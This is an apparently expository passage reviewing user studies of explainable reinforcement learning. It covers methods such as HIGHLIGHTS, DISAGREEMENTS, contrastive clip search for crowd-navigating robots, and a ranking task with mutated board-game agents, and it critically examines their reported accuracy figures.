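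According to the first version of the paper, Amitai and Amir compared confidence only among participants who had chosen correctly. Those who recognised the better frog from separate videos were about as confident as those who recognised it from contrastive ones. The comparison leaves out participants who picked the wrong frog, and we would need to know how confident they were to judge whether confidence is a useful warning sign.

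The ratings from the highway experiment were similarly inconclusive. Most participants thought both methods equally beneficial. Among the rest, more people found DISAGREEMENTS helpful and free of irrelevant material, but more found HIGHLIGHTS pleasing to watch. Solomon and colleagues also found that satisfaction was a poor predictor of accuracy. Average satisfaction was 4.98 for the familiar board, 4.90 for the most contrasting board and 4.61 for random boards, with no significant differences, even though the contrast group made better choices.

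### Separate choices about the same three agents

Participants in the Frogger experiment compared every pair of agents but never ranked all three. Amitai and Amir did not tell them when an agent appeared in more than one comparison. A participant could therefore prefer the expert to the limited-vision agent, the limited-vision agent to the mid-range agent, and the mid-range agent to the expert, without realising that these choices were inconsistent.

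DISAGREEMENTS compares only two agents at a time. With two videos per pair, comparing three agents means watching six videos, and comparing ten means watching 90. Amitai and Amir list an extension to more than two agents as future work.

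## Ranking crowd-navigating robots in pairs and all at once (2023)

In the study by Du and colleagues, 40 people chose between pairs of robots and then ranked three robots. The Pac-Man and Frogger studies collected only pairwise choices, so this is the most direct evidence on how well the same viewers manage both tasks. In the Frogger study, the contrastive clips differed from the ordinary highlights in layout as well as content, so either could have affected the results. The robot study removed this uncertainty by showing two robots heading for the same goal in every clip and changing only how the situation was chosen.

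### Three robots from one training run

Each robot had to reach a goal by crossing a space where ten simulated people were walking, without touching anyone. Its control program came from *Decentralized Structural-RNN for Robot Crowd Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2020). The simulator's floor measures 12 by 12 metres. The people sometimes change direction on the way to their destinations, and they head somewhere new as soon as they arrive. At every step, the robot picks a speed along each of the floor's two axes.

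Du and colleagues saved three snapshots of the program during training and treated them as three robots. The worst had trained for 5 million steps, the middle one for 7.4 million and the best for 12 million. Their mean rewards per run were 10.0, 16.5 and 21.5 respectively. Liu and colleagues trained their own robot for 10 million steps, so even the worst of the three had half as much training.

The scoring rules that Liu and colleagues used help to interpret the rewards. A robot earns 10 points for reaching its goal and 2 points for every metre it gets closer to it. It loses 20 points for hitting someone and a little for coming within 25 centimetres of a person. If the 2023 study kept these rules, a robot that starts 6 metres from its goal and arrives safely earns about 22 points (12 for progress and 10 for arriving). A robot that hits someone halfway there ends up with −14 points (6 for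 progress minus 20 for the collision).

If every run ended in one of these two ways, the mean rewards would imply that the worst robot collided in about 33% of its runs, the middle robot in 15% and the best in 1%. These percentages are only illustrative, because real runs vary in length and some end when time runs out. But they suggest why it matters which clips people see. At these rates, the middle and best robots would both arrive safely in at least five runs out of six, so a viewer would usually have to choose between two successes.

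That viewer might well prefer the faster robot, but these scoring rules hardly reward speed. Points for progress depend on how much closer the robot ends up, however long it takes, so a slow robot and a fast one earn about the same if both arrive in time. Since mean reward determined the correct answer, someone who judged two safe arrivals by speed could be marked wrong for a sensible choice.

### Why a simple disagreement test fails

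DISAGREEMENTS, the method from the Frogger study, suits agents with a short list of actions. The ball-collecting agent in the study by Solomon and colleagues, for example, could only move forward, turn left, turn right or pick something up. The crowd robots' actions are continuous. They can choose any speed within a range, so the method would count 0.50 and 0.51 metres per second as a disagreement, although nobody watching could tell them apart. As a result, it would pick out almost the whole run.

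One solution is to ignore differences below some threshold, such as 0.1 metres per second. Du and colleagues object that the choice of threshold can greatly affect which clips the program selects, and that someone would have to tune it by hand for each new application. They measure the size of the difference instead. If the two robots choose actions *a*⁽¹⁾ and *a*⁽²⁾, each a list of *m* numbers, the action divergence is

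*d*ₐ = Σᵢ (*a*⁽¹⁾ᵢ − *a*⁽²⁾ᵢ)²

If both robots move right at 0.6 metres per second, but one also moves up at 0.8 and the other down at 0.2, their action divergence is 0² + 1.0² = 1. For the robots moving at 0.50 and 0.51 metres per second, it is 0.0001, so tiny differences have almost no effect on the measure, even without a threshold.

The formula also works without Q-values, which estimate how good each action is in a given state. The network designed by Liu and colleagues estimates how good the current state is, but not how good each action is. HIGHLIGHTS calculates a state's importance from Q-values, so it couldn't be applied to these robots without some change.

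Large differences in action don't always add up to a visible difference in behaviour. Du and colleagues give the example of two agents that always do the opposite of each other but keep reversing direction. Their actions differ greatly at every step, yet they stay close together. The method therefore also compares where the robots end up, using the squared difference between their final states:

*d*ₛ = Σⱼ (*s*⁽¹⁾ⱼ − *s*⁽²⁾ⱼ)²

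If one robot reaches its goal at (5, 5) while the other is still at (2, 1), the state divergence is 3² + 4² = 25, counting only their positions.

A run's total score is the sum of the action divergences at each step, plus the state divergence weighted by a constant α. With ten steps like the one in the example and α = 1, the total would be 10 + 25 = 35. The formula adds the state divergence when at least one robot reaches its goal. If time runs out first, it uses an optional term that the designer can choose.

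Neither divergence accounts for which robot did better. A run where the better robot takes a strange detour can score as highly as one where the worse robot does, so a high-contrast clip could make the worse robot look better.

### Searching for a crowd that separates the robots

The program looks for high-scoring runs by changing how the crowd behaves. It sets up two copies of the same scene with one robot in each. At every step, it chooses an "environment action", which can change anything in the scene except the robots, and applies it to both copies. Each robot then responds according to its own policy. The same sequence of environment actions always produces the same run, so the program can recreate any run to show it.

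Sharing the environment actions keeps the comparison fair, but the two crowds could still differ if people reacted to the robots. A robot that made people step aside would soon face a different crowd from its rival. In the simulator built by Liu and colleagues, the people avoid each other but ignore the robot. The designers chose this so that the robot couldn't earn a high reward by forcing everyone out of its way. If the 2023 study kept this setting, the ten people walked the same paths in both copies.

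The search method comes from safety testing. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) used it to find situations in which aircraft with a prototype collision-avoidance system would nearly collide. They also developed a version that runs two systems in parallel and looks for situations where only one fails. Du and colleagues adapted the idea to look for any large difference in behaviour, whether or not a robot fails.

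Both studies used Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm that tries many sequences of choices and gradually concentrates on the promising ones. Each run starts from the same position. The algorithm keeps a tree of the environment actions it has already tried, with the average score of the runs that followed each one. In the version that Lee and colleagues describe, it chooses between the branches at each point in the tree by calculating

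*Q* + *c*√(ln *N* / *n*)

where *Q* is the branch's average score, *N* is the number of times the search has reached this point, *n* is the number of times it has taken this branch, and *c* controls how much it explores. The second part of the formula gives a bonus to branches that the algorithm has rarely tried.

Suppose the search has reached the same point 20 times. It let the crowd spread out 15 times, for an average score of 8, and closed a gap in front of the robots five times, for an average score of 7. With *c* = 4, spreading out gets 8 + 1.8 = 9.8 and closing the gap gets 7 + 3.1 = 10.1. The search therefore closes the gap again, because five tries are too few to show that it is the worse option. When the search reaches a point that isn't yet in the tree, it adds that point and chooses at random until the run ends. It then updates the averages along the path it took.

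The program keeps a list of the highest-scoring runs. After a set number of runs, it turns the best one into a clip.

Lee and colleagues also reward their search for choosing likely events. They point out that a search that is free to do anything can nearly always produce a failure, such as an oncoming car swerving into your lane too late for any driver to avoid it. The score used by Du and colleagues doesn't reward likely events, so the top clip may show the crowd doing something very unusual. The clip shows that the robots can behave differently, but gives little indication of how often they do.

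Each search covers one pair of robots and one starting position, so comparing *N* robots takes *N*(*N* − 1)/2 searches per starting position. That is three searches for three robots and 45 for ten. Du and colleagues compared three robots from two starting positions. The robot travelled either from the bottom left of the floor to the top right or from the top left to the bottom right. This took six searches and produced six clips.

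For the baseline, they made another six clips by choosing environment actions uniformly at random. These clips also showed the robots in pairs, so any advantage of the searched clips must come from the situations shown, not from seeing both robots together.

The user study is evidence for choosing high-contrast situations, but it doesn't test whether tree search finds them better than a simpler method would. A simpler program could have simulated many random crowds, scored each run with the same formula and shown the highest-scoring one. If its clips had worked as well, the tree search would have been unnecessary. *Autonomous system safety* (Du, 2023), a doctoral dissertation that includes this work, describes the search as computationally efficient.

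### Six choices, then a ranking

Du and colleagues recruited participants, half men and half women, through Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid each $4 for completing the survey. They mention no bonus for correct answers, whereas the Pac-Man and Frogger studies both paid one. Participants first saw an example of the navigation task. The survey identified the robots by number so that their names gave no clue to their quality.

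In the first part, participants watched six clips. After each one, they chose the better robot, briefly explained why and rated how hard the choice was. In the second part, they watched three clips covering all three pairs, then ranked the robots from best to worst. They also explained their ranking and rated how easy it was to tell apart robots ranked next to each other.

The published description doesn't state whether each person saw both types of clip. Each type received 120 pairwise answers and 40 rankings. If all 40 people saw both types, each gave three pairwise answers and one ranking per type, which matches the six clips in the first part. The totals would also fit two separate groups of 20, with each person giving six pairwise answers and two rankings.

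Participants probably all saw both searched and random clips, rather than being split into two groups that each saw one type. Du and colleagues used different start and goal positions in the two parts of the survey to keep the parts independent, and they had only two layouts. Someone who saw one type of clip would have needed both layouts for the six clips in the first part, leaving none for the rankings. Someone who saw both types could have watched three searched and three random clips from one layout, leaving the other for the rankings.

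### What people got right

| Clips | Better robot of a pair | Exact order of three robots |
|---|---|---|
| Random crowd behaviour | 65 of 120 (54.17%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Searched crowd behaviour | 114 of 120 (95.00%) | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Expected from guessing | 50% | 16.7% |

Searched clips raised accuracy by 41 percentage points on pairs and 35 points on whole rankings. With random clips, people did hardly better than chance on pairs. Guessing would produce 65 or more correct answers out of 120 about one time in five.

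Du and colleagues report no significance tests, but the counts allow a rough check. The gap on pairs is far too large to be explained by who happened to take part, even allowing for three answers from each person. The gap on rankings is less secure because there were fewer of them. If everyone gave one ranking with each type of clip, the least favourable split is 26 people right only with searched clips, 12 right only with random clips and two wrong with both. The p-value would then be about 0.03. Any other split would make it smaller, so the advantage in rankings is probably real too.

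The improvement on pairs also looks large compared with the Pac-Man results. The odds of a correct choice were 114/6 = 19 with searched clips and 65/55 = 1.18 with random ones, for an odds ratio of about 16. Amir and Amir found ratios of 2.38 and 3.06 for HIGHLIGHTS over random clips. The comparison is rough because the games and agents differed and Amir and Amir's figures came from a statistical model that accounts for repeated answers. Part of the difference may also be because the robots' random clips were unusually unhelpful.

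### Only six clips of each type

These calculations suggest that other people would answer similarly after watching the same clips, but they don't show how well the method would work if someone ran it again. Each method produced one clip for each pair of robots in each layout, so the comparison is based on only six clips found by search and six random ones.

Du and colleagues give only the overall accuracy, so we can't tell how much it varied between clips. The 54% for random clips could mean that people were unsure about all of them, or that some clips clearly favoured the better robot and others the worse one. For example, if each random clip received 20 answers, 19 people could have been right on each of three clips and only two or three on each of the others, for the same total of 65 correct answers. A new set of random clips might then have given a very different result.

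The 95% accuracy for searched clips leaves less room for such variation, because only six of the 120 answers were wrong. If each clip received about 20 answers and all six mistakes were about the same clip, about 14 of its viewers would still have chosen correctly. So for these three robots, the situations with the greatest contrast nearly always made the better robot look better.

The difference between the two tasks is harder to interpret. Accuracy fell by 30 points from pairs to rankings with searched clips and by 24 points with random ones, but getting a whole ranking right is a stricter test than getting a pair right. People also answered after one clip in the first part and after three in the second, and each person saw a different layout in each part.

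Differences between the layouts might balance out if about half the participants started with each one. Participants picked a number from 1 to 4, which determined their layout, but Du and colleagues don't report how many started with each layout. If most started with the same one, some of the fall in accuracy could be due to the other layout being harder.

Everyone also chose between pairs before ranking all three robots. By then, participants had practised on six clips and might have learnt what to look for, which would make the fall in accuracy look smaller. They might equally have been tired or bored, which would make it look larger. A study could separate these possibilities by having half the participants rank the robots first.

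There is slight evidence that the first part helped. People were close to chance when they compared pairs using random clips, but better than chance when they ranked the robots using random clips. Guessing would produce 12 or more correct rankings out of 40 less than 3% of the time. If participants saw both types of clip, they may have learnt from the searched ones how a good robot behaves and applied this to the random ones. Alternatively, the three clips in the second part could have been clearer.

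### How easy the differences looked

After each pairwise choice, participants rated its difficulty on a nine-point scale. For searched clips, 56% of the answers were "very easy" and none were "very hard", compared with 28% and 8% for random clips.

People found 28% of the choices with random clips very easy, or about 34 of 120, which is surprising given how rarely they chose correctly. If all 34 were correct, only 31 of the other 86 can have been, or 36%, which is well below chance. So either people were wrong about some choices they found very easy, or something in the clips led them towards the worse robot when they found the choice harder. In both cases, random clips would have misled some viewers, not just left them unsure.

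After the rankings, participants said whether they agreed that it was easy to tell the robot they had ranked worst from the middle one, and the middle one from the best.

| Robots, as each person ranked them | Found it easy with random clips | Found it easy with searched clips |
|---|---|---|
| Worst and middle | 80% | about 70% |
| Middle and best | 35% | about 80% |

Searched clips made the top two robots much easier to tell apart, by people's own account, but did not help with the bottom two. The fall from 80% to 70% for the bottom two is only about four people out of 40, so it doesn't suggest that searched clips made that pair harder to distinguish.

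Du and colleagues conclude that watching agents in ordinary situations becomes less useful once the agents are good, because good agents behave alike most of the time. This fits the reward calculation, in which the middle and best robots would both succeed in most runs. It matters in practice because people choosing an agent will probably care more about the difference between the best two candidates than between the worst two.

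But the ratings are weaker support than they appear, because they refer to the order each person gave, not the true one. With random clips, 28 of the 40 rankings were wrong. Someone who ranked the worst robot second and the middle robot last would have been describing the best and worst robots when asked about the top two. The 35% therefore combines judgements about different pairs.

People who found the robots easy to tell apart often ranked them in the wrong order. With random clips, 32 people said it was easy to tell their worst and middle robots apart, but only 12 people ranked all three correctly, so at least 20 of the 32 got some part of the order wrong. Accuracy figures for each pair of robots would better test whether curation matters most among good agents, but Du and colleagues report only the totals.

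## Ranking six board-game agents without a short summary (2022)

Du and colleagues had people rank three robots after watching three clips. Dodge and colleagues asked people to rank six agents and gave each participant up to two hours to watch games and study charts. Participants could choose what to look at, and had far more time than any behaviour summary lasts. Dodge and colleagues call this exercise the Ranking Task and propose it as a general way to test explanations.

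The agents played a version of noughts and crosses on a 9 × 4 board, where the first player to get four in a row wins. Most people know the basic idea, and the games are short enough to watch several in one session.

### Damaged copies of one network

Each agent's neural network takes the board as input and estimates the chances that playing on each square will lead to a win, a loss or a draw. The agent scores each square by subtracting the chance of a loss from the chance of a win, so a square with a 60% chance of a win and a 30% chance of a loss scores 0.3. The agent then picks one of the highest-scoring squares, with a little randomness, so two agents can play each other many times without repeating a game. The scores are used roughly like Q-values, although the network learned them from games that continued with random moves.

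Dodge and colleagues trained one network for 125,000 games against an opponent that moved at random, after which it won 98.2% of the time. They then made damaged copies by changing the network's weights, the numbers that its behaviour depends on, which are arranged in layers. In each copy, they picked one layer and added a random amount to every weight in it. They drew these amounts from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10. A larger standard deviation usually did more damage. Six layers and four noise levels gave 24 "mutant agents", five of which joined the undamaged original in the study.

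The idea comes from software engineering, where programmers check their tests by planting small faults in a program, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, and counting how many the tests catch. Mutants need no further training, so a researcher can make many and choose the ones that differ by the right amount.

The mutants may also be unrealistic. Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that random noise might not resemble the systematic errors of real systems. The Pac-Man agents and crowd robots, which differed in how much training they had, are probably closer to the agents a buyer would encounter. A mutant might even be easy to spot, for example if it assigns a high score to a square that is already taken, because a well-trained network scores such squares very low.

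### An order that depends on the opponents

To set the ground truth, Dodge and colleagues ran a round-robin tournament in which every pair of agents played 1,000 games.

| Agent | Standard deviation of noise | Tournament wins out of 5,000 | Wins against random moves | Wins against agent 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 4,470 | 98.2% | 97.5% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 3,811 | 94.2% | 96.4% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 2,712 | 92.9% | 77.8% |
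| 4 | 1 | 2,017 | 73.0% | 85.8% |
| 5 | 1 | 1,474 | 81.4% | 90.9% |
| 6 | 1 | 503 | 48.0% | – |

The total number of wins determined the correct order. Agent 1 is clearly the best and agent 6 is no better than a random player, but the middle of the order is less certain. Agent 3 beat agent 4 by only 526 games to 474, and two equally good agents would finish at least that far apart about one time in ten. Agent 3 ranked higher because it did better against the other strong agents. For example, it won 332 games against agent 2, while agent 4 won 60.

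Agent 5 beat the random player more often than agent 4 did. Against agent 6, the results of the three middle agents reverse their tournament order (the figure for agent 5 follows from the tournament totals). Someone who judged these three by how they played against the weakest opponent would have had good reason to rank them in reverse. A tournament is a sensible way to define the best player, but the middle places might have changed with different opponents.

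Individual game results are also a poor guide when two agents are close in strength. Agent 3 won 52.6% of its games against agent 4, so a viewer who only counted wins would need about 1,000 games to have a 95% chance of picking the better agent. The explanations are meant to help people judge the quality of an agent's decisions, so that they need far fewer games.

### Up to two hours with the agents

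Dodge and colleagues recruited ten people, aged 20 to 68, by posting flyers around the community. They tested each person separately in a lab and asked them to think aloud. The agents were named after randomly assigned colours, so the names gave no clue to their ranking. After a tutorial, participants chose two agents to watch and went through the game move by move, with one of three charts below the board.

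Scores Through-Time adds a column for each move, showing the agent's scores for all 36 squares and highlighting the square it chose. Scores On-the-Board splits the same information into 36 small charts, laid out like the board, so people can follow the score of a single square. Scores Best-to-Worst sorts the scores for each move from highest to lowest, which produces a descending curve.

If an agent fails to block three in a row, a clip shows the mistake but not the reason for it. The charts show whether the agent gave the blocking square a low score or narrowly preferred another move. One participant noticed that an agent had "very low scores for obvious defensive moves that it missed".

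After each game, participants filled in a form about what had happened, what the agents had done well or badly, whether the chart had helped and what the agents should change. They also rated both agents' expertise from 1 to 5. The form followed a version of the After-Action Review, a procedure the US Army devised for learning from exercises. Participants could use their forms as notes. The researcher then asked whether they were ready to rank the agents or wanted another game and, if so, between which agents.

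### Better at the ends than in the middle

Two of the ten participants ranked all six agents correctly. If everyone had guessed, the chance of two or more perfect rankings would have been about 1 in 11,500. Of the other eight, one placed four agents correctly, one placed three, five placed two and one placed none.

That makes 29 correct placements out of 60, compared with an average of 10 from guessing. Of the 31 wrong placements, 23 were off by only one place. The exact-order accuracy of 20% doesn't show how small most of the errors were. Placement counts, however, don't measure how many pairs people put in the right order.

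Seven people placed agent 1 correctly, and seven placed agent 6 correctly. Five placed agent 2 correctly, three placed agent 3, three placed agent 4, and four placed agent 5. If ten people guessed at random, the chance that at least three would place a given agent correctly is more than one in five, so the results for agents 3 and 4 are weak evidence that people could place them at all.

Dodge and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that close agents need better explanations. That is reasonable for agents 3 and 4, but part of the pattern arises because an agent in the middle of a ranking has two neighbours to swap places with, while an agent at either end has one. If everyone knew the correct order but swapped one neighbouring pair at random, each end agent would be out of place in one ranking out of five, and each middle agent in two out of five. The middle agents would therefore look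 harder to rank even if every pair were equally easy to confuse.

Participants overrated Agent 5 more often than any other agent. Five placed it too high, three of them by two places, and one placed it too low. Its good record against weak opponents may have misled those who overrated it, though Dodge and colleagues don't analyse which games led to which mistakes.

The average expertise ratings people gave after each game followed the true order more closely than their final rankings did. Dodge and colleagues suggest that researchers could build a ranking from such ratings instead of asking for one at the end. Some of the improvement may come from averaging, because one person's mistakes offset another's. Averaging the ten final rankings also gives nearly the right order, with only agents 4 and 5 nearly tied.

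### Explanation resolution

Dodge and colleagues define explanation resolution as the smallest difference in performance that an explanation lets people see. The term is an analogy to a microscope's resolution, the shortest distance at which an observer can still tell two points apart. Almost anyone could tell an expert from a beginner after one game, but telling two experts apart requires a high-resolution explanation, and some agents may be too similar for people to tell apart with any explanation.

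To measure resolution, they add up how far each agent is from its true place:

*L* = Σᵢ |*r*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ|

Here *r*ᵢ is the place a person gives agent *i*, and *t*ᵢ is its true place. Swapping only agents 3 and 4 gives a ranking loss of 1 + 1 = 2. Reversing all six gives the maximum of 18, and guessing gives 11.7 on average. Ranking loss gives more information about each person than a pairwise judgement, which is either right or wrong.

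But ranking loss counts how many places each agent is off, regardless of how much the agents differ in performance. Swapping agents 3 and 4, which were almost even in their games against each other, adds 2 points to the loss, the same as swapping agents 2 and 3, which finished 1,099 wins apart. To estimate the smallest difference people can see, a researcher would also have to compare the errors with the performance gaps between the agents. The loss also depends on how similar the chosen agents are, so losses from studies that use different agents can't be compared directly.

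Dodge and colleagues also wanted an alternative to asking people to predict an agent's next move. With 36 squares to choose from, hardly anyone names the exact move, and near misses count as failures. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024) later addressed this problem in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy* by scoring predictions more finely. They applied this scoring to a lab study of 86 people with 36 possible actions.

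### Watching more games or studying each one

Six agents form 15 pairs, so seeing each pair once takes 15 games. Even the four people who watched the most games saw a median of 13. This group included both people who ranked all six agents correctly, and its members placed 4.25 agents correctly on average. The five people who spent longer on each game placed an average of 2 correctly.

Unusual results mislead people less when they watch more games. One of the two participants who ranked every agent correctly watched 34 games, about eight of which were upsets. In one upset, agent 6 beat agent 1, but this participant also saw agent 1 beat agent 6 four times. The participant who placed no agents correctly had seen agent 1 only once, in a loss to agent 3, and ranked it too low.

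But the advantage of watching more games came from only two of the four people who did so. The other two placed two and three agents correctly, hardly more than the people who watched fewer games. Participants also chose their own strategies, so those who watched more may have been quicker to understand the game.

Keeping track of the results was difficult too. One participant listed the winners but not the losers, and then couldn't tell whether agent 6 was bad or just unwatched, although it had played in three of the seven games they had seen. The other participant with a perfect ranking drew a diagram of each agent's opponents and results, used it to find gaps, and watched a few more games to fill them. People given a short summary chosen by a program don't have to do this work, but they also can't check an impression they doubt.

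### Whether the charts helped

The 2022 study can't show whether the explanations improved participants' rankings, because everyone had them. People who watched many games often answered "nothing" when asked what in the chart had helped. They may have relied mainly on who won, although Dodge and colleagues observed them hovering over the charts. The review forms could also have helped participants rank the agents. Dodge and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people found more of an agent's faults with explanations and the review procedure than with explanations alone.

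Ten people are too few to estimate how well the public would do, and this group was unusually technical. Four had backgrounds in engineering, two in computer science, and the other four in art, English and finance. Dodge and colleagues meant the study to explore how people approach the task, and they warn against generalising from it.

Dodge (2022) reports a larger follow-up in his doctoral dissertation, *Explanations and Processes to Enable Humans to Assess AI*. It had 87 participants in eight groups, including a group without charts. Participants ranked four agents, with a fixed amount of time for each game, and some groups could see two or three charts at once. With four agents, the maximum ranking loss is 8 and guessing gives an average loss of 5.

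| Charts shown | Mean ranking loss (lower is better) | Mean liking (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Through-Time and On-the-Board | 3.60 | 5.20 |
| On-the-Board and Best-to-Worst | 3.80 | 4.44 |
| None | 3.82 | 2.91 |
| Through-Time | 4.36 | 5.08 |
| Through-Time and Best-to-Worst | 4.40 | 5.56 |
| All three | 4.55 | 4.82 |
| Best-to-Worst | 4.60 | 4.00 |
| On-the-Board | 4.73 | 3.91 |

People without charts ranked the agents better than five of the seven groups with charts. Dodge suggests that the two best combinations worked because the charts answered different questions. However, he reports no significance tests, and with about 11 people per group, differences of this size could easily arise by chance. The results therefore don't show that charts made people worse at ranking, but they also give no good reason to think charts helped.

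The agents in the follow-up were also very similar. The top two split their 1,000 games 499 to 501, but participants who swapped them in their ranking lost 2 points. The average loss across the groups was about 4.2 points. A group of 87 people guessing at random would rarely average a loss that low, so participants did learn something from the games. They still disliked having no charts by a wide margin, and the combination they liked most ranked only fifth for accuracy.

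## When selected clips give a wrong impression

Viewers of a short summary can't choose what to watch, unlike the people who ranked the board-game agents. Even an accurate recording can make the weaker agent look better.

### How a revealing clip can favour the weaker agent

In this invented example, agent A succeeds in 80% of scenarios and agent B in 70%. Their results are independent, so A's result in a scenario doesn't help predict B's.

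| Result | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Both succeed | 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% |
| Only A succeeds | 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% |
| Only B succeeds | 0.2 × 0.7 = 14% |
| Both fail | 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% |

Only A succeeds in 24% of scenarios and only B in 14%, so A wins 63% of the scenarios where their results differ. If a program picks one of these scenarios at random and the viewer chooses whichever agent succeeded, the viewer will be wrong 37% of the time. A viewer who goes by the majority of five such clips will be right about 74% of the time. Reaching 95% would take about 37 clips, far more than a short summary holds.

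Contrasting clips still work better than random ones. A random scenario shows no difference between the agents 62% of the time, and the viewer then has to guess, so accuracy is only 55% with one random clip and 64% with five. But A fails in 37% of the contrasting clips and B in 63%, although their true failure rates are 20% and 30%. A viewer who took these clips as typical would think both agents much worse than they are, and the gap between them much wider.

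Accuracy can even fall below chance if the program selects the most dramatic differences. Suppose A fails by crashing and B, the worse agent, fails by stopping just short of its goal. A rule that gives crashes the highest scores would pick only from the 14% of scenarios where A fails and B succeeds, so every clip would favour B. The crowd-robot study also selected clips for contrast, so it risked showing unrepresentative differences, though its clips nearly always favoured the better robot. Highlights of a single agent can mislead too, as Amitai and Amir suspected when their expert frog looked indecisive in one clip.

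### Eleven ways to pick Frogger clips

Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, built three Frogger agents with known strengths and weaknesses, then tested which clips let people see them. The "optimised" agent detected cars at a moderate distance, tuned for good results. The "high-vision" agent detected cars more than twice as far away, which made it overcautious on the road. The "fear-water" agent lost 10,000 points in training whenever it died in the river, twice the reward for reaching a lily pad, and never learned to jump onto the logs.

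| Agent | Average level reached | Lives lost in the river | Lives lost to cars | Lives lost by running out of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 4.6 | 2,395 | 1,051 | 14 |
| High-vision | 2.0 | 411 | 888 | 3,027 |
| Fear-water | 1.0 | 0 | 3,604 | 2,396 |

The table covers 2,000 test games per agent, with three lives in each. The fear-water agent lost every life in every game.

Sequeira and Gervasio picked clips by how common a situation was, how consistently the agent acted in it, and how favourable the agent judged it to be. To find common and rare situations, their program counted the agent's visits to each state. To measure consistency, it calculated

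ξ = −Σ *p* ln *p* / ln *N*

where *p* is the share of visits on which the agent took each action and *N* is the number of possible actions. A frog that always jumps up from a given state scores 0, and one that splits its jumps evenly between four directions scores 1. If it jumps up 70% of the time and in each other direction 10% of the time, the score is 0.68. Low scores mark "certain" moments and high scores "uncertain" ones.

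A high point is a state that the agent values at least as much as any state that could come next, and a low point is a state that it values no more than any of those next states. High points tend to show the agent doing well, and low points tend to show it in trouble.

Six types of summary contained four clips of a single kind, each about five seconds long. Three types combined clips of opposite kinds, such as two of common situations and two of rare ones. Another had six clips, one of each kind. The last was a single longer clip of the agent's most likely route from a low point to a high point.

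Sequeira and Gervasio surveyed 82 Mechanical Turk workers and analysed the answers of 77, leaving out five who had failed most of the quiz or rushed the survey. Each person saw six of the eleven types, so each type had between 36 and 50 viewers. Participants watched all three agents side by side, then marked the regions where each agent spent more time and those where it needed more practice. The regions were the river, the road, the grass between them and the grass at the bottom.

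Sequeira and Gervasio compared these answers with the time each agent spent in each region and the lives it lost there. In the table below, 0 means the answers matched the agent's record and 1 means they differed as much as possible.

| Clips | Time: optimised | Time: high-vision | Time: fear-water | Practice: optimised | Practice: high-vision | Practice: fear-water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
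| High points | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Low points | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Certain | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Uncertain | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Common | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Rare | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| High and low points | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| Certain and uncertain | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
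| Common and rare | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| One of each kind | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| Single sequence | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.62 |

No type of summary worked for every agent. Rare situations gave an almost perfect picture of where the optimised agent needed practice, but a very poor one for the high-vision agent. Low points showed where the fear-water agent spent its time but misled people about the other two. Averaged over the six columns, the mix of common and rare situations did best (0.22), followed by common situations alone (0.24), and rare situations alone did worst (0.48). Someone choosing between unfamiliar agents wouldn't know which clips suited which agent, so a mix that is rarely very wrong may be the safest choice.

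The practice scores can mislead because they count only lives lost in a region and leave out those lost by running out of moves. The fear-water agent lost no lives in the river because it never got onto the logs, so a participant who correctly said it needed practice there would have disagreed with its record. This probably explains some of the high scores in the last column. The high-vision agent lost 70% of its lives by running out of moves, so the practice scores also leave out its main weakness.

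Participants also rated how likely each agent was to reach advanced levels and how much help it needed. Sequeira and Gervasio checked whether the average ratings put the three agents in the right relation to one another, again on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is perfect. Clips of common situations scored 0.00 for levels but 0.73 for help, while clips of rare situations scored 0.92 for levels and 0.03 for help. A mix of the two scored 0.06 on both.

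Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that showing only good or only bad moments can mislead people. Their results for clips of low points support this, with scores above 0.5 on both ratings (lower is better). But clips of moments when the agent was certain, which they count as favourable, scored 0.09 for levels and 0.02 for help, about as well as any mix. The same clips gave a poor picture of where the high-vision agent spent its time and needed practice. A summary can therefore misrepresent an agent's weaknesses and still help people compare it with others. This evidence is tentative because the researchers did not test whether the differences between these scores were statistically significant.

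### Judging an agent in an unfamiliar room

The Frogger clips showed agents in the same kind of game in which participants had to judge them. But a buyer may need to know how an agent will perform in a new environment. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) studied this with agents that had to reach a goal in a simple grid of four connected rooms.

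Each participant watched ten clips of one type. Random clips showed ordinary runs from the agent's usual starting room. Critical clips also started there, but included the moments when the agent was most certain of its action. For diverse clips, a separate program steered the agent to a random reachable spot in the grid, and then the agent took over. Frost and colleagues steered the agent there because placing it directly could have created situations that would never occur.

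An agent can also misidentify critical moments. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018), which used a driving simulator, two of the states that one agent treated as critical were false alarms. A viewer who recognises a false alarm learns something about the agent's judgement, but a layperson might just see a car driving normally.

Frost and colleagues gave Mechanical Turk workers one of two tasks. In the behaviour task, participants saw the agent in an unfamiliar room and chose which of three videos showed what it did next. The agent did well from its usual room but usually failed from the unfamiliar one. The researchers designed the two incorrect videos to show a success and a different kind of failure. In the success task, participants predicted whether an agent would reach its goal from various rooms.

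| Clips | Chose the agent's real behaviour | Predicted success or failure correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4% (10 people) | 63% (19 people) |
| Critical | 15% (10 people) | 64% (17 people) |
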